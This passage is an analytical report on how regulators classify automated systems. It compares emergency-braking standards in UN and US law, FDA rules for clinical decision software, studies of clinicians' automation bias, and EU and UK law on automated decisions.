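
Germany's paper at the same meeting focused instead on making AEB do more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), it suggested work on braking for pedestrians at night and for people in a vehicle's blind spot. It also proposed considering AEB alongside systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal, which could be relevant to crashes like the one in Paris.

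The French and German aims can conflict. A system that brakes earlier or for more kinds of object will prevent more crashes, but it will usually also brake unnecessarily more often. After a French workshop on AEB reliability in January 2026, the working party agreed to set up an expert group that Germany and Japan had proposed. OICA warned at that meeting that wider tests could increase false activations, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

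The new group first met in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), its tasks include writing requirements for braking for pedestrians at night and studying collision avoidance at higher speeds. On false activations, its task so far is only to investigate whether avoiding them is feasible.

At a meeting in Tokyo in November 2026, the group agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group also agreed on a timetable under which a new 03 series would enter into force in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years. The timetable is ambitious, since the group's draft work plan in April had scheduled only the formal submission of the text for September 2028.

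### Where AEB is compulsory

From July 2022, the European Union required newly approved types of car and van to have AEB that responds to vehicles and obstacles ahead. From July 2024, it also required AEB for pedestrians and cyclists on new types. Each requirement extended to every new car and van two years after it first applied.

Australia's existing rule uses the UN requirements for collisions with other cars. The Australian Government draft would require AEB to handle pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, from November 2027 for new models and November 2028 for all new vehicles.

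### Momentary braking and automated driving

J3016, the most widely used classification of driving automation, does not treat a system that brakes a car on its own as a simple form of self-driving. The standard, published by the engineering standards organisation SAE International, has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could).

Under J3016, a system is driving automation only if it performs some of the steering or speed control on a sustained basis. The standard excludes AEB because it intervenes only for a moment in a hazardous situation and does not change the driver's role. A car with AEB and no other such technology is at level 0, the same as a car without it. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, puts a car at level 1 even though the driver switches it on.

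The standard is voluntary, but UN law also separates AEB from autonomous driving. A car needs approval for AEB under Regulation 152, while the regulation adopted in June 2026 covers systems that do the driving. Acting without a request and driving autonomously are therefore different legal categories. A test based on whether a human initiated the action leaves out how long the system acts, which also matters. An AI agent can work for hours after a request, while AEB acts without one but brakes for only a second or two.

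Regulation 152 has a rule for cars that have both AEB and an automated driving function. While that function controls the car's speed, the manufacturer may suspend AEB or change when it warns and brakes, without telling the driver. The car must still avoid collisions at least as well as it would with AEB on and a person driving.

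## The US standard that covers both kinds of braking

The United States doesn't apply the Geneva regulations and covers both kinds of braking help in a single standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 for cars and other light vehicles in May 2024. The standard's purpose clause, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers drivers who "do not apply the brakes" and drivers who brake too weakly.

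The standard defines an AEB system as one that detects an imminent collision with something in or near the car's path and automatically controls the brakes to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The definition does not mention the driver, so a system can qualify whether it starts the braking itself or adds to the driver's braking.

Brake assist that responds only to the pedal does not meet this definition because it doesn't detect collisions, and Standard 127 doesn't require it. The US standard addresses the same two driver failings as the Geneva regulations but relies on the car's forward sensors for both.

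### Dynamic brake support

NHTSA used to treat the two functions separately. In November 2015 it added both to its New Car Assessment Program, which tests new cars and publishes the results for buyers. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a warning. Dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too lightly to avoid a crash. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which adopted Standard 127, mostly drops the two names and treats both functions as parts of AEB, though a car still needs both to pass the standard's tests.

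Suppose a driver at 90 km/h sees a queue ahead, misjudges the distance and brakes gently. Brake assist would probably not respond to such a light press, but dynamic brake support could, because the car's sensors show that the gap is too short for gentle braking.

| | Must the driver brake first? | Must the system detect an obstacle? | Which rule tests it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake assist | Yes | No | UN Regulation 139 |
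| Dynamic brake support | Yes | Yes | US Standard 127 |
| Crash imminent braking | No | Yes | US Standard 127 and UN Regulation 152 |

Under a test based on human initiation, dynamic brake support would count as assistance because it does nothing until the driver presses the pedal. But the driver in the queue example has not recognised an emergency. The system detects it from sensor data, just as crash imminent braking does. The same sensors and software can perform both functions, in which case the name depends only on whether the driver pressed the pedal before the system braked.

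Neither of the two UN regulations clearly covers such a system. Regulation 139 covers systems that infer an emergency from how the driver brakes, and the tests in Regulation 152 check what the car does when the driver doesn't brake.

### What the car must do in the tests

US law has carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of requiring type approval. The agency can test the vehicles afterwards and pursue recalls. A test can use any speed within the ranges below, and the car must not touch the vehicle ahead.

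| Vehicle ahead | Speed with no manual braking | Speed with manual braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking, after travelling at the test car's speed | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

These requirements are much stricter than the UN's. UN Regulation 152 allows a car approaching a stationary one at 60 km/h to hit it at up to 35 km/h, and it allows some test runs to fail. Standard 127 allows no contact at 80 km/h and doesn't specify a share of runs that may fail.

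In the runs with manual braking, a controller presses the pedal about one second after the collision warning. It presses just hard enough that the brakes would slow the car at 0.4 g without help from AEB. That is 0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 3.9 m/s², less than half of what good brakes can achieve on a dry road.

At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 43 metres to stop. If it braked from the same point at only 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), it would hit the stopped car at about 75 km/h. In this example, the driver starts the braking, but the system has to supply more than half of it.

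By the formula in the previous section, a car braking at 9 m/s² must start 1.2 seconds before the predicted impact to stop from 80 km/h, and 1.5 seconds before to stop from 100 km/h. Swerving takes only about 0.8 seconds, so a car that meets the US standard must sometimes brake while the driver could still avoid the crash by steering. This makes unwanted braking more likely, because the driver may already be planning to change lanes.

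That is probably part of why the tests above 80 km/h all include manual braking. As with brake assist, extra braking surprises a driver less if they have already pressed the pedal. The driver's own braking also removes some of the speed. Whether the driver brakes first still matters in Standard 127, but as a condition of particular tests.

The runs with manual braking can also reveal a system that stops helping when the driver touches the brake pedal. This matters because the driver's input prevented AEB from activating in eight of the fatal Finnish crashes.

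The pedestrian tests include no manual braking. A dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and the car must avoid contact at maximum test speeds of 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. Some runs take place in near-total darkness, once with low beams and once with high beams. NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur in the dark. Regulation 152 does not yet have such night tests. The purpose of Standard 127 covers a driver who sees a pedestrian and brakes too weakly, but none of its tests reproduces that situation.

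### Unwanted braking and the off switch

Two tests check for false activations, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which can look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The limit is:

a_peak − a_manual < 0.25 g

Here a_peak is the car's highest deceleration and a_manual is the deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce. With no manual braking, peak deceleration must stay below 0.25 g, about half of what Regulation 152 requires in a real emergency. If the driver is braking at 0.4 g, it must stay below 0.65 g.

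The agency runs both tests with and without manual braking, so the same limit applies to automatic braking without driver input and to excessive braking added when the driver presses the pedal. Regulation 139 has no comparable test for brake assist. But the US tests cover only two situations, and a car could pass both and still brake needlessly for a shadow or a bridge. Like Regulation 152, Standard 127 sets no maximum rate of false activations on real roads.

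Instead of these tests, the agency also considered requiring carmakers to document how they designed their systems to avoid false activations, or requiring cars to store data about each intervention, but the standard requires neither. Stored data might have been more useful in the long run, since it could show how often cars brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

Standard 127 bans almost any control that lets the driver switch AEB off or weaken it below the required performance. The exceptions cover police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive and times when another system that interferes with AEB is active. In nearly all cases, AEB must return to its normal setting the next time the vehicle starts. Regulation 152, by contrast, allows an off switch with safeguards.

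The US standard also gives the driver no right to interrupt the braking, whereas Regulation 152 does. But it does not expressly forbid a car from cancelling AEB when the driver floors the accelerator, as the taxi in Paris did. The tests don't settle whether a car may do this, because the accelerator is released after the warning unless cruise control is on.

### The dispute over what is practicable

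US law requires vehicle standards to be practicable and objective. NHTSA argued in 2024 that Standard 127 was practicable because many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the obstacle in its tests, even at speeds higher than those used in the ratings programme. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

The agency also explained why voluntary measures were not enough. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, largely because 20 carmakers had pledged in 2016 to fit it. But to meet the pledge, a system only has to cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, the insurers' research institute that helped broker the pledge. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph and then hits the obstacle would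 qualify. NHTSA pointed out that most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph.

Carmakers objected that avoiding contact at up to 100 km/h was practically impossible with existing technology. In November 2024 NHTSA responded to petitions for reconsideration in a Federal Register notice with the same title as the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected the petitioners' other requests.

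The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, then asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. After President Trump took office in January 2025, a general freeze on new regulations delayed the November amendments until 20 March, according to NHTSA (2025). In April 2026 the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation and the freeze had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

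On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay. Large carmakers would have to comply from September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small ones from September 2032. In the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light.

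This may be consistent with the 2024 findings. Some cars can avoid a crash repeatedly at moderate speeds while many others still fail at 80 km/h or at night, and cars must perform very consistently to meet a rule that allows no contact. But the announcement included no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how far the cars fell short or whether two more years would be enough.

The agency also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and for comments on whether the requirements are practicable. These requests suggest the final changes could affect more than the dates.

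Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It argued that the 2029 deadline already gave carmakers enough time and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also said the delay was hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy driverless cars faster, since those cars rely on automatic braking.

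The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029, since a car can count towards it with a system far below the standard. The point about preparation time is stronger. The Department of Transportation (2023) originally proposed giving carmakers three to four years after the final rule. The 2024 rule gave them more than five, and the new proposal would give them more than seven. The number of deaths the two-year delay would cause is uncertain, because most cars sold in that time will have AEB that prevents at least some of the crashes.

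### Cars without a brake pedal

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The requirement comes from Standard 135, the general standard on car brakes, which dates from 1995. Popa (2026) reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* that the change would help Tesla's Cybercab and the robotaxi company Zoox.

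Such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. Stopping distance is measured from the moment someone applies force to the brake pedal. In a car without a pedal, it would be measured from the moment the automated driving system sends the electronic command to brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The firm adds that a pedal within passengers' reach could be a hazard, because someone might press it and interfere with the automated system.

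A car without a brake pedal has no use for brake assist or dynamic brake support, since there is no driver's braking to strengthen. Standard 127's test runs with manual braking could not be done on such a car, at least as written. The runs without manual braking would still make sense, because a driverless car must also avoid stopped cars and pedestrians.

In its proposal, NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to order a stop or how the car should respond, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The agency also leaves it to future standards to address whether a driverless car brakes at the right moments.

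The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents licensing and enforcement officials, asked the agency to settle the first question before removing manual controls. In its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the association argued that police and rescue workers also need a way to control these vehicles in an emergency, especially when the automated system has failed. Measuring stopping distance from the car's own command does not give a firefighter a way to keep the car from rolling.

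### What a rule gains and loses by starting from the hazard

Standard 127 requires a vehicle to avoid a hazard, such as a stopped car ahead, in several situations. The regulator does not have to decide whether dynamic brake support is assistance or autonomous action, and a carmaker cannot escape a test by arguing that the driver started the braking. The limit on false activations also applies whether or not the driver has braked.

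The main drawback is that the regulator has to choose the hazards in advance. Standard 127 tests braking for other vehicles and pedestrians, but not for cyclists. Pedal-based brake assist can help with a cyclist, a fallen tree or anything else the driver has noticed, because it doesn't need to recognise the object. A rule for AI that started from hazards would have the same drawback. It could cover a chatbot and an agent equally if both could help with a cyberattack, but only for the kinds of harm the regulator had thought to include.

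A hazard-based rule can also overlook the person using the system. Standard 127 specifies in detail what the car must do, including the pitch of its warning sound, but gives the driver no right to interrupt the braking. A regulator could add that right without splitting the standard in two, but would first have to recognize that acting without the driver creates a separate problem.

Putting everything in one standard can also delay the easier requirements along with the harder ones. The proposed delay is based on difficulties at high speed and in poor light, but it would also postpone the requirement to help a driver who brakes too gently at 70 km/h in daylight. NHTSA could have set separate dates within the same standard, as its 2023 proposal did by giving carmakers an extra year for some pedestrian requirements.

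## Medical software: advice a doctor can check and diagnosis without one

US law on medical software depends largely on whether a professional can check the output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A device may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device.

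### The four conditions

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software must meet all four of its conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
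3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

To qualify for the exemption, software must let a doctor check its output, but that isn't enough. Software that measures a tumour on a scan is a device even if a radiologist reviews every measurement, because it analyses an image. Software that advises patients is also a device, so a diabetic patient's insulin calculator stays under FDA oversight even though the patient starts it and enters the numbers.

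Whether software that reads only records and guidelines is exempt depends mostly on the review condition. The FDA recommends telling the doctor what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how the developer built and tested it, and what data are missing for the patient. Two of the agency's examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out those that best match the patient, while the depression program counts as a device because it does neither.

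The condition is that the developer intends the software to let doctors review the reasons for its advice. Developers do not have to show that doctors actually review them, although the FDA notes that some may need to run usability tests.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

In September 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its guidance (transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance*, 2022) relied heavily on automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. The agency reasoned that a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer without thinking than the top item on a list, and that in an emergency the doctor has less time to consider anything else. Software that gave one specific answer, or that supported urgent decisions, therefore failed the third condition.

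The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance, allow software that gives a single recommendation, and stop automatically counting urgency against a product, MedTech Dive reported. Some companies welcomed the guidance's clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Law professor Barbara Evans filed a second petition for withdrawal in 2023, according to *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* (McCarty, 2023). The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) argued that the FDA was ignoring Congress's exemption for software that supplements a provider's care without directing it.

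The critics had a reasonable textual argument, since the four conditions mention neither urgency nor the number of options. But a doctor needs time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA's position on urgency is easier to defend than its position on single answers.

The FDA's January 2026 revision mostly follows that distinction. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction.

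| Software for a doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of arthritis treatments | Exempt if it meets the other conditions | Same |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Risk of future heart problems, from routine data | Device | No enforcement, on the same terms |
| Risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
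| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

"No enforcement" means that the software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this leniency. They also criticise it for making such changes without public comment and for not making clear where the line falls between 24 hours and the more distant future. They think the FDA may have put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many of the old policies remain.

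The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary on the physicians' website KevinMD, objects that developers will decide when a single recommendation is justified, under commercial pressure to interpret the term broadly. This is a serious weakness, because whether a patient has only one reasonable treatment is a medical judgement that the doctor is supposed to be able to check. But when there is only one good option, adding poor alternatives would not help the doctor.

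### A test that no specialist reads

IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic damage to the blood vessels of the retina, which can eventually cause blindness. It works without the specialist who would normally make the diagnosis. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year. It analyses images and gives a specific diagnosis, so it could not qualify for the exemption. The FDA authorised it as a device in April 2018.

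Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which worked from more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

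Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates the software finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so roughly half the referrals are unnecessary. A specialist will soon correct a needless referral, but the 13 missed patients may wait a year for their next test. No one at the clinic is likely to notice that they were missed, so the regulator needs to know the error rate before the product goes on sale.

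The FDA later cleared other systems that work the same way for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. A trial of this sort is feasible because the systems have a narrow task and use a standard kind of photograph.

### Three categories for billing

American doctors bill for their work with codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Since 2021, an appendix to the codes has classified medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) gives an example of each, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* contains the definitions as revised in May 2026.

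| Category | Revised definition, in brief | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Provides relevant data but derives no score or classification and draws no conclusion | Assessing the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram |
| Augmentative | Derives a new measure, such as a risk score, but does not interpret it independently | Estimating how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow |
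| Autonomous | Derives measures and interprets them without a doctor's involvement at the time | Retinal imaging for diabetic eye disease |

According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel that maintains the codes made the revision because applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way. The electrocardiogram example shows the difficulty, because the software now seems to fit the augmentative category better if it produces a numerical risk score.

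Autonomous software has three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. At level II, the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to cancel the software's action before it happens. At level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes, much as AEB brakes unless the driver overrides it.

A program can therefore be classed as autonomous for billing even though the doctor still makes the decision. Software that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider might well count as autonomous at level I, yet the FDA may choose not to regulate it. The AMA classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care, whereas the FDA's exemption also depends on what data the software uses and whether the doctor can review the basis for its advice.

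### Why human initiation does not sort these cases

A nurse starts the retinal test by photographing a patient's eyes, and a doctor starts the treatment program by opening it. A rule based on whether a human starts the software would treat the two alike, but the law exempts the treatment program and requires evidence for the retinal test.

The test also fails for software that runs unprompted. A sepsis alarm monitors records and alerts the doctor without being asked, and it is a device. A reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination can also appear unprompted, but the FDA lists such reminders among its exempt functions. The doctor has time to check the vaccination schedule, whereas a sepsis warning may require action before anyone can examine the reasons for it.

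Brake assist would do badly under the medical test because the driver starts the braking but has no time to review why the system has added force. Vehicle regulators accept this because they can test the system in advance and the driver can release the pedal. Medical regulators also require evidence in advance when they cannot count on a doctor's review.

### Generative AI strains the review condition

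Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request, makes the review condition harder to apply. A paper on misdiagnosis, *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models cannot meet it. A model's explanation for its advice is another output and may not reflect how the model reached that advice. A model may also cite a real study that does not support its claim, and the doctor will discover this only by reading the study.

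The argument about explanations may be too strong. The FDA asks for a summary of the general method and for the information behind a recommendation, and a doctor can compare a proposed drug with a treatment guideline without knowing how the model works internally. The problem with citations is more practical. If a doctor has to read every source to find the bad one, the software saves little time, and a busy doctor may not read them all.

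In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that describes a gradual scale instead of a single line. One axis runs from giving information, through directing action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could cause (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency thinks advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". A chatbot's advice could therefore rank as riskier even if the chatbot takes no action.

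The discussion paper is not guidance, and the FDA has not settled on this approach. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but finds the line between informing and directing unclear. It warns that sharp jumps in the requirements would lead manufacturers to design products around the category boundaries instead of the risk. The existing exemption carries the same danger, because a manufacturer can turn a single answer into a list by adding a few alternatives.

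*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations representing health care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of these devices. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is stronger if doctors often fail to catch the software's mistakes.

### Whether clinicians do check

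Doctors tend to describe themselves as careful users. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice trainees in Germany, one trainee said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Results from experiments that include deliberate errors are less reassuring.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 46%.

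Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The study shows that a clinician can receive an explanation and still miss the error. It does not show that the review condition is useless, because these images are a weaker aid than the study reports and patient details that the FDA recommends.

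Training does not remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive ChatGPT advice on six cases, either with errors planted in three of them or with none planted. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those given the flawed advice averaged 73%, against 85% for the others.

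Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and disregard good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, barely above the 74% scored by doctors without it. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

All four experiments used test cases, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful when they are tired and busy. But the FDA could use the same method. Before exempting a program because a doctor can check its advice, the agency could require the developer to plant known errors in that advice and count how many the intended users catch.

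## European law on automated decisions and assisting tools

US law exempts some medical software because a doctor can check its advice. European data protection law makes a similar distinction for decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his overview, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, that the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

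An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply regardless of who starts the process. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, where the applicant starts the process by clicking a button. A test based on whether a person started the process would treat that refusal as assistance.

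### The incentive to add a signature

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explained that the word means a process that is "totally automated". Under a literal reading, a lender can avoid Article 22 by paying one employee to approve the computer's refusals. An employee who approves 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, hardly enough time to read the file.

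Under guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, which represented data protection authorities until 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the oversight is meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, whose staff had confirmed the deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

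### The SCHUFA judgment

A company can also separate the software from the decision by leaving the decision to another company. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

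The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to an administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it found the effect significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

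The Court also explained that if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, OQ would have nobody to ask for the logic behind the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain that logic, because it would not have decided anything, and the bank generally would not know it and so could not explain it either.

The judgment thus classifies a tool by its influence on the outcome, even if its maker calls it assistance. But the Court did not examine how carefully the bank's employees had worked. It relied on the German court's account of how banks use the scores, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly", and a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of a score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 30 of them anyway because of their income, the score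 changed 65 outcomes. If it would have refused 90 anyway, the score changed only 5. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to show bank staff the same applications with different scores.

In February 2025 the Court added to the duty to explain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of which data the check had used and how. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Under this ruling, SCHUFA's answer to OQ would probably be insufficient.

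### Britain's new test and the EU's proposed changes

According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

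The new wording makes a token signature harder to defend. British organisations also have less need for one, because they can now fully automate a decision without fitting one of the old exceptions, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender, for example, can usually automate a refusal lawfully without hiring someone to sign it.

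The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 that would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also specified that automation could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

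The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to agree at first. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EDRi network welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next hold three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

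### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on a system's intended use. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit and education. A system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

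| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
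| It prepares for an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome for the case |

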